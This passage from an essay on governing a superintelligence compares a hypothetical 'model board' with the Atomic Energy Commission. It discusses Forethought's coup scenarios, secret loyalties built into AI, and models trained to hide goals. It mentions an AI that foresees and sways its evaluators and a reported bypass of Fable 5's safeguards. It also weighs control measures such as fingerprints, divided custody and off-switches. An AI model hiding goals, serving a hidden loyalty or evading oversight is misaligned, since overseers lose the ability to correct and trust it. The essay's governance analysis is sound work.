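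In 1957 the commission published a study estimating that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. In the mid-1960s, when companies were planning much larger reactors, its experts revised the study and found that the toll could be many times higher. The commission did not release the revision until 1973. By then engineers from its own laboratories were testifying at public hearings that they doubted the commission's assumptions about emergency cooling.

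The evidence does not show that the commission ignored safety. It separated its regulatory staff from its promotional staff in 1961, and no accident at a commercial reactor is known to have killed a member of the public while the commission existed. In 1971 a new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry that the commission would no longer fight political battles for it. But critics had little reason to trust the commission when it found a reactor safe, because it also wanted reactors built. The Joint Committee was a weak check, since many of its members were as enthusiastic about atomic energy as the commissioners.

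For-cause protection did nothing to prevent this kind of capture. It kept the president from punishing commissioners but gave them no reason to publish bad news about their own programmes. The model board would have a stronger form of this conflict, because it would both direct the superintelligence and decide which of the resulting harms to disclose to the public.

### Abolition and the new regulator

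By the early 1970s environmental groups, courts and members of Congress were attacking the commission's double role. The oil embargo of 1973 gave the government another reason for reform, because it wanted one agency to develop every source of energy. In October 1974 President Ford signed the law that abolished the commission, which closed the following January.

The law divided the commission's work. Licensing and safety went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which also had five members. Weapons production and energy research went to an agency under a single administrator, and in 1977 to the Department of Energy, whose head sits in the president's cabinet. Congress thus stopped using an independent board to run weapons production, though it kept one to regulate reactors.

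The U.S. Code's *Establishment and transfers* still calls the NRC an "independent regulatory commission". The text on FindLaw lets the president remove its members on the same three grounds as the 1946 Act. For half a century, no president removed a member.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within eighteen months and to reconsider its radiation standards. On 13 June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the commission under President Biden and whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said that the president had given no cause and had acted illegally. A White House spokeswoman said that organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". A Republican commissioner, Annie Caputo, resigned that summer, which briefly left three members. In January 2026 Trump appointed as chairman Ho Nieh, a nuclear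 engineer who had joined the commission the month before.

The dismissal clause remains in the statute, but courts are very unlikely to enforce it after the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The NRC licenses and fines private companies, which is executive work under that ruling. Some critics of the NRC welcome more presidential control because they think excessive caution has made reactors slow and expensive to build. Others see the old conflict returning, since a president who wants many new reactors can now dismiss the people who judge whether they are safe.

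### Dahl on experts and nuclear weapons

Robert Dahl, who called rule by experts "guardianship", thought the problem was more basic than the design of any agency. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985), he argued that Americans had lost control of the most important decisions about nuclear weapons to a small group of officials and experts. Citizens who delegate a decision keep the final say and can take the decision back. Dahl thought that citizens had not set the terms for decisions on nuclear strategy and no longer understood the subject well enough to set them.

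Defenders of guardianship have to show that the experts know both what is right and how to achieve it. Dahl doubted both claims. Choosing a nuclear strategy means deciding whether to threaten millions of civilians and how much risk of war to accept for deterrence. A physicist or a general is not trained to settle such questions. Their technical knowledge is also narrower than it looks. Nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so predictions about one rest on guesses about how frightened leaders would behave.

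The hydrogen bomb debate supports him. Oppenheimer's committee knew more about the physics than almost anyone, but its strongest argument was a moral one, about genocide. The Joint Chiefs replied that it was folly to call one weapon more moral than another, which is also a moral opinion. Smyth, who had studied such questions for eight years, acknowledged to Truman his own "lack of special competence". McMahon accused the scientists of going beyond their expertise, but the same charge applied to him and the generals.

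One answer to Dahl is that nuclear decisions leave no time for democratic deliberation, since a president warned of an attack may have only minutes to respond. Another answer is that open debate would reveal to an enemy the information it most wants.

Both answers are convincing for launching a missile but much less so for policy. The government took more than four months after the Soviet test to decide on the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners unanimously told Truman that public discussion would reveal no secrets, because the general principles were already well known. Truman still tried to keep the question out of the newspapers, and senators who favoured the bomb debated it behind closed doors. A public debate might have ended in the same decision, but voters would have heard Lilienthal's objections before Truman acted.

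Dahl did not think ordinary voters already knew enough. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) he proposed assemblies of about a thousand citizens, chosen by lot, who would study one issue for up to a year with help from experts. Such an assembly could not direct a superintelligence hour by hour, but it could advise the legislature on which uses to prohibit.

Dahl's argument counts against the model board, whose members would be guardians in his sense. It also counts against leaving everything to a president. Truman was elected, but he settled the question in a ten-minute meeting after hearing mainly from people who agreed with each other. Voters could judge the decision only after he had made it.

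### Bombs and superintelligence

The AEC shows that a democracy can put a decisive weapon in civilian hands while foreign dangers are growing. It also shows that owning a weapon gives an agency little control over it if someone else can order its delivery. A law that gave a board ownership of a superintelligence's computers, but let the president direct their use in the national interest, would repeat the arrangement of 1946.

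The comparison is weaker on custody. A bomb can deter an enemy while it sits in a vault, so the commission could lock up the cores without making the stockpile useless. A superintelligence is useful only while it is running. If hospitals and air defences relied on it, the board could not keep it locked away until a president made a case for using it. A superintelligence could also be copied, unlike a plutonium core, and one stolen copy could run wherever the thief had enough computing power.

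A superintelligence also differs from a warhead in that it can advise its owners. The commissioners of 1949 got their advice from people, whose motives they could question and whose disagreements they could see. A board in command of a superintelligence would often have to ask the system itself, because no human adviser would understand the question as well. An obedient system would follow an instruction to answer honestly, but the board would still choose what to ask. Four members who favored a plan could ask only about its benefits, and outside experts might not know enough to notice what was missing.

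The greatest difference is that a superintelligence could design its own successor, which a bomb cannot do. The hydrogen bomb required new reactors, years of theoretical work and the return of scientists who had left Los Alamos after the war. The commission therefore had to ask for a decision, which gave opponents a chance to object. A superintelligence could improve its successor during ordinary work, through many small changes that nobody thought important enough to bring to a president or a legislature. Unless its standing instructions required approval before any new version took over, there might never be a meeting like the one on 31 January 1950 at which someone could reject the change.

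## A board in command of a superintelligence: who could check it or overrule it

If the courts uphold President Trump's dismissal of Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve, she will have no way to stay in office. Guards will cancel her pass, the rate-setting committee will stop counting her vote, and traders at the New York Reserve Bank will keep working without her. Judges can enforce either a governor's dismissal or her tenure because a central bank controls nothing that could stop a court.

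A board in command of a superintelligence might be able to resist the removal of one of its members, because the officials who came to remove the member could depend on the system that the member helped to command.

### One dismissal, step by step

Suppose a country's constitution, unlike the US constitution, lets the legislature protect the model board's members from dismissal without cause. The board is split four to three against letting the police use the superintelligence to search private messages. The president accuses one of the four of leaking secrets to a company in which she owns shares, shows her the evidence, gives her time to respond and then dismisses her.

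Years earlier, to keep out hackers and impostors, the board gave the superintelligence a standing instruction to accept votes only from people on a list, and to change the list only when four members voted to. The dismissed member is still on the list, and only the three members who want her gone will vote to take her off. The superintelligence therefore still accepts her votes, which settles the dispute for the moment, before any judge has read the evidence.

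Without her, the board would split three to three and could not authorize the searches. A successor who agreed with the president would add a fourth vote for them. The president therefore has a motive to find that she committed misconduct, which her allies have a motive to overlook.

She sues, and a year later the highest court rules that the evidence is sound and the dismissal lawful. Her three allies still refuse to take her off the list. They say, and may sincerely believe, that the president's staff chose which secret documents the judges saw and that the police will soon be reading the opposition's messages. The outcome then depends on who controls the data centres.

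### If the board controls the data centres

Marshals arrive with the court's order. Under its standing instructions, the superintelligence still takes commands from the seven people on its list, and the technicians, who work for the board, cannot change that list without four votes. The four members can resist without ordering any violence. They can have the system lock the doors, move copies of itself to other sites and publish accurate warnings about which hospitals would lose service if anyone cut the power.

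The government has few good ways to respond. The legislature cannot withhold money, because the board has its own funding. The army could storm the buildings, but if its supplies and communications run on the system, its commanders would first have to guess what the system will do. The police could try to arrest the four at home, and fear of prison might well make them give in. If they didn't, the government would have to risk using force against an opponent that could plan better than the government's generals.

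If the court had instead found the accusation false, the same arrangement would have helped uphold the law, because the president could not have stopped the system from counting her vote.

### If the executive controls the data centres

Now suppose that the energy ministry runs the data centres and that the court finds the accusation false. The president declares that judges cannot tell a commander-in-chief who may direct the country's defences, and orders the operators to put a successor's name on the list. If the standing instructions prevent this, the operators can retrain a copy of the system without them. The board can still meet and vote, but no system carries out its orders. It is like the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the country's bombs but had to deliver them whenever the president asked.

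The operators might refuse, but the staff of Turkey's central bank followed a legally doubtful decree in 2019. A president would also have to persuade fewer people as the system took over running its own data centres.

A court might therefore be unable to remove a board member if the board ran the data centres, or to stop the president from removing one if the president ran them.

### The letter that switched off two AI models

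A president might be able to overrule the board without dismissing anyone. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That Friday, the Commerce Department sent it a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using them. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

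The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws.

The legal basis was also doubtful. The department relied on its power over exports, but someone who sends a question to an AI model never receives the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The official in charge of export controls said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). A customer sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

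These doubts did not keep the models running, because Anthropic complied with the order before disputing it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the order a misunderstanding but said it was complying. A president could send a similar letter to the operators of a board's data centres, and the board might lose the use of its system long before a court decided whether the letter was lawful.

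The power to switch a system off also lets the executive influence how it behaves when it comes back on. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the government on a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most advanced models and a share of its computing power for joint research. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

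The two sides negotiated in private, and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that the next company has no clear guidance. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the episode turned the government's voluntary arrangement for testing new models into licensing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says the government had still not published that arrangement in October.

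According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A board that enforced the same two prohibitions would have reason to expect similar treatment, though this earlier dispute does not prove that the June order was a punishment.

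Switching off a superintelligence could be much harder. People who lost Fable could use other models, so the government risked little. A president who switched off a system that ran hospitals and air defences would cause a disaster and take the blame. The executive's power to stop the system would therefore be greatest in the early years, before the country depended on it.

### Why OpenAI's board lost, and what automation would change

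OpenAI's board used its clear legal authority to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The four directors who approved the decision did not warn Microsoft, the largest investor. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the episode at a trial in 2026. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he feared that employees would leave en masse and tried to hire Altman and Greg Brockman, a co-founder who had decided to leave with Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports, and three of the four directors resigned.

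OpenAI's directors had the votes to fire Sam Altman, but they depended on people and money they did not control. That dependence would have constrained them just as much if they had been right about Altman, so it is an unreliable check. It could still restrain a board that abused its command of a superintelligence, if the board still needed outside people and money after automation.

Employees would lose most of their influence over the board. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to help. If a superintelligence could do the work of its own engineers, their resignations would not stop it.

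Investors would have little influence either. The model board has its own funding, and a superintelligence could probably earn far more than it cost to run.

Control over computing power is the check on the board most likely to last. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, explained at the trial why OpenAI had needed a rich backer: "If there is no funding, there is no big computer." A superintelligence would also need a big computer, with constant electricity and new chips every few years. A foreign government that refused to supply chips would have to wait for the existing ones to wear out or become outdated. Cutting the electricity would work immediately, but only someone with access to the power supply and a willingness to accept the damage could do it.

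### From governing board to world government

Foreign governments might not be able to restrain the board for long. Forethought argues that the governing board of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) project, which would have the final say over the system's rules, could become a de facto world government. If the AGI quickly improved itself into a superintelligence, the project could gain an overwhelming lead over everyone else. It might automate nearly all of its economy, build an army in a short time and disarm other countries without bloodshed. Nobody could then force the board to share its power, though it could choose to.

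Forethought calls this scenario speculative. It depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much the leading project can do without outsiders. If rivals stayed only a few months behind, or if the project still needed foreign factories, the board would have to bargain. Other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment to obtain a copy of the system, but they would have to act before the project's lead became too large.

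Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to end up as a world government, because its own government has far more force, can watch the company and can take it over. The order to Anthropic in June 2026 was a mild example of that power. No domestic authority has the same power over a government project. The model board would be unusual because it would be part of the state but protected from its elected leaders. The law that kept the president from controlling the board would also weaken the president's ability to stop it, and the president is the authority best placed to do so.

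Forethought, which would have several democratic governments share control, reasons that going from one person in charge to a hundred million people with representation is eight tenfold increases in the number of people who count. By that crude measure, a board of seven that answered to nobody would be less than one tenfold increase better than a dictator.

### Whether seven votes are safer than one

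Seven people are still harder to corrupt than one. The table shows how often the people willing to seize power would have enough votes to do it, assuming that everyone who might serve is equally likely to be willing and that each person decides independently.

| Chance that any one person is willing | Single commander | Four votes of seven | Five votes of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 0.3 per cent | 0.02 per cent |
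| 30 per cent | 30 per cent | 13 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 23 per cent |

A board helps a lot if most candidates are trustworthy and much less if many are not. Requiring five votes protects better against a seizure of power, but it lets three members block an order the country urgently needs.

The figures are too optimistic because members would not decide independently. A president who named four of them could choose all four for loyalty. A war might lead several members at once to believe that only they could be trusted with the system. An ambitious member might use the superintelligence to work out which arguments would persuade each colleague.

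Plotters have usually had to worry that their partners would betray them. If four board members expelled the other three, each of the four would wonder who would be next. But in the same vote they could instruct the system never to accept an order expelling any of them. An obedient superintelligence can make conspirators' promises to one another credible in the same way that it can make a government's promise to the public credible.

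The four would also need far fewer helpers than earlier plotters did. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions, provided that other forces stayed out. Coups have been rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. Military robots that answered to the board would remove that obstacle. Forethought warns against AI systems with a "singular loyalty" to one person or a small group, and a superintelligence that obeyed any four members without limits would fit that description.

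Voting would not protect the board against a secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its official commander but works for someone else. Forethought thinks the greatest risk comes from the heads of AI companies. A chief executive whose engineers had all been replaced by AI could order the AI to build a hidden loyalty into its next version, which would pass it on to later ones. The board might vote for years without noticing that the system was serving the chief executive. Researchers have already trained AI models to hide a goal until they can act on it, although secretly doing this to a major system would be hard today.

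Forethought also warns about exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable AI. In the dispute over the dismissed member, her allies could ask the superintelligence to find weaknesses in the president's case and predict how each judge would vote. Judges and legislators with only ordinary advisers would be badly outmatched, even if the board broke no law.

### Checks that fail together

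*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in dividing a central bank's accountability into transparency (its published minutes), answerability (its leaders' testimony to legislators) and sanctions (the chance that politicians will replace those leaders). Each can work when another is weak. For example, a governor whose published reasoning is obscure still has to testify and may be replaced. Legislators can judge the testimony because they can see the inflation figures and have economists on their staff.

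Rost then imagines a superintelligence that governs some area of policy itself, under a limited legal mandate. Publishing its reasoning would achieve little if nobody could follow it. Legislators could question it but could not tell whether its answers were good, so they would not know when to impose a sanction. The system might also be able to evade sanctions, and it could foresee and influence the measures people would use to judge it. All three checks depend on the overseers' ability to judge the system's work, so all three fail when the overseers lose that ability.

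People in command of a superintelligence would be easier to hold to account, in some respects, than an AI system. A legislator who reads an instruction to search private messages can object to it without understanding how the system searches. Rost points out that replacing an official has no equivalent for an AI system, but the government can replace or imprison a board member, at least if someone can enforce the order.

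Overseers would also struggle to judge whether the board used the system well. Suppose the board tells the system to prevent cyberattacks, and the system recommends disabling part of a neighbouring country's network. Neither the board nor the legislature can tell whether a milder measure would have worked. If the legislature questions the board, the members can only repeat what the system told them, so even completely honest testimony would not help the legislature decide.

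The checks on a board could also fail together because all of them might depend on the superintelligence, a possibility that Rost's case does not rely on. The system could keep the records that auditors read, help members prepare their testimony and control the doors that marshals would have to pass through to remove a member. A central bank's staff can write misleading minutes, but they cannot keep the police out of the building. A board willing to misuse the system against one check could misuse it against the others, even if its overseers understood what it was doing.

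### Writing the terms of command into the system

The dispute over the dismissed member became dangerous because the board could decide who belonged to it. Better standing instructions would take that power away from the board. The superintelligence would add or remove a member only after receiving a judgment digitally signed by most of the highest court's judges. While the case continued, the superintelligence would keep essential services running but accept no new goals.

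This would enforce a dismissal even if the board controlled the data centres, because the member's vote would stop counting as soon as the judges signed. Nobody would have to enter them by force. No central bank law can be enforced automatically like this.

The judges would then become the obvious target, because a president who could appoint or frighten enough of them would control the list. Some disputes would also end without a clear judgment. Forethought says it is not obvious what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis when authorities disagree about the law. The pause would also favour whoever wrote the existing instructions.

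Whoever controls the computers might also retrain a copy of the system without these terms. Preventing that requires dividing control of the machines.

### Dividing control and setting an end date

Forethought recommends that different teams handle different stages of an AI system's development, so that no single team can change it secretly. After training, several organisations would keep a fingerprint of the system, a short code calculated from its contents that would reveal almost any later change. Large groups of autonomous weapons would need orders from several people, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

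The same approach could separate command from physical control. The board would issue instructions, another agency would run the data centres, and a third body would hold the tools for retraining the system and check its fingerprint. The president could not replace the system with an altered copy just by ordering the operators to do so, and the board could not stop the operators from obeying a court. Forethought proposes an off-switch for autonomous weapons that does not depend on the system's judgement, and a similar switch for the superintelligence would help if the other safeguards failed.

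Several bodies could then stop the system, though none could redirect it alone. Each could also use the threat of stopping it to get something else, as a government could with an order like the one of June 2026. The law could reduce this danger by exempting hospitals and power stations from ordinary stop orders. In a war, however, divided control might make the response too slow, which would be the president's best argument for putting everything under one authority.

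An end date would deal with a board that refused to leave. The Roman Republic gave a dictator full power in an emergency, but for no more than six months. Rost recalls Cincinnatus, who took the office in 458 BC, ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rome relied on custom and on its ability to punish a dictator who stayed. An obedient superintelligence could enforce the limit without either, by no longer accepting the board's orders after a fixed date unless the legislature had voted to renew the board's authority. Forethought also proposes a time limit and cites the precedent of Intelsat, the international satellite organization, which began under temporary rules that its members later renegotiated.

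If the legislature had to renew the board's authority every two years, the board could defy the courts for at most two years, which is still long enough to do permanent harm. Legislators might also renew the authority automatically for fear of interrupting the services the board provided, so those services would have to continue after a lapse. And a vote every two years would bring back much of the electoral pressure that fourteen-year terms are meant to remove.

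### Rival systems for the overseers

Courts and legislators would be less outmatched if they had capable AI systems of their own. Forethought wants AI developers to give auditors, officials and representatives of all parties access to their systems' strategic abilities, because secrecy leaves a few people with an enormous advantage. It proposes much narrower access to the ability to design weapons, with several parts of government overseeing how that ability is used.

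A legislature could use its own system to compare the board's instructions with the law, look for missing records and test whether a milder measure would have stopped a cyberattack. This would help with the problem Rost raises, because the overseers could again judge the work for themselves. Rost also thinks that several superintelligent systems with different objectives might check one another, although this would give up some of the advantages of a single authority.

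The rival system would have to come from a different developer, because a company that built both could hide the same loyalty in each. But the second developer's system might be weaker and miss what the first one concealed. Forethought therefore argues against putting all advanced AI development into a single project unless other risks make it necessary. A country that already had a single project might have no independent system to give its courts.

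Someone would also have to command the rival system, and a legislature's leaders could misuse it too. The system would be safer if it could only read records and report on them, with no access to weapons or public services. Members of every party could be given its reports, so that the majority could not hide an embarrassing one.

People would have to agree on all these terms early, because four members who already commanded a superintelligence would have little reason to accept an end date, as would a president who already ran the data centres to give them up. Forethought hopes for agreement before anyone knows who will hold such power, because at that point even powerful people would have reason to fear that someone else will get it.

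Under these terms the dispute over the dismissed member would probably end peacefully. The president would take the accusation to court. The superintelligence would accept no new goals while the judges considered the case, and the legislature's own system would examine the evidence of the leak. If the judges upheld the dismissal, her vote would stop counting when they signed the ruling. But the president would then appoint a successor, and the new majority could lawfully let the police search the messages. Only a prohibition that the board could not change would prevent that.
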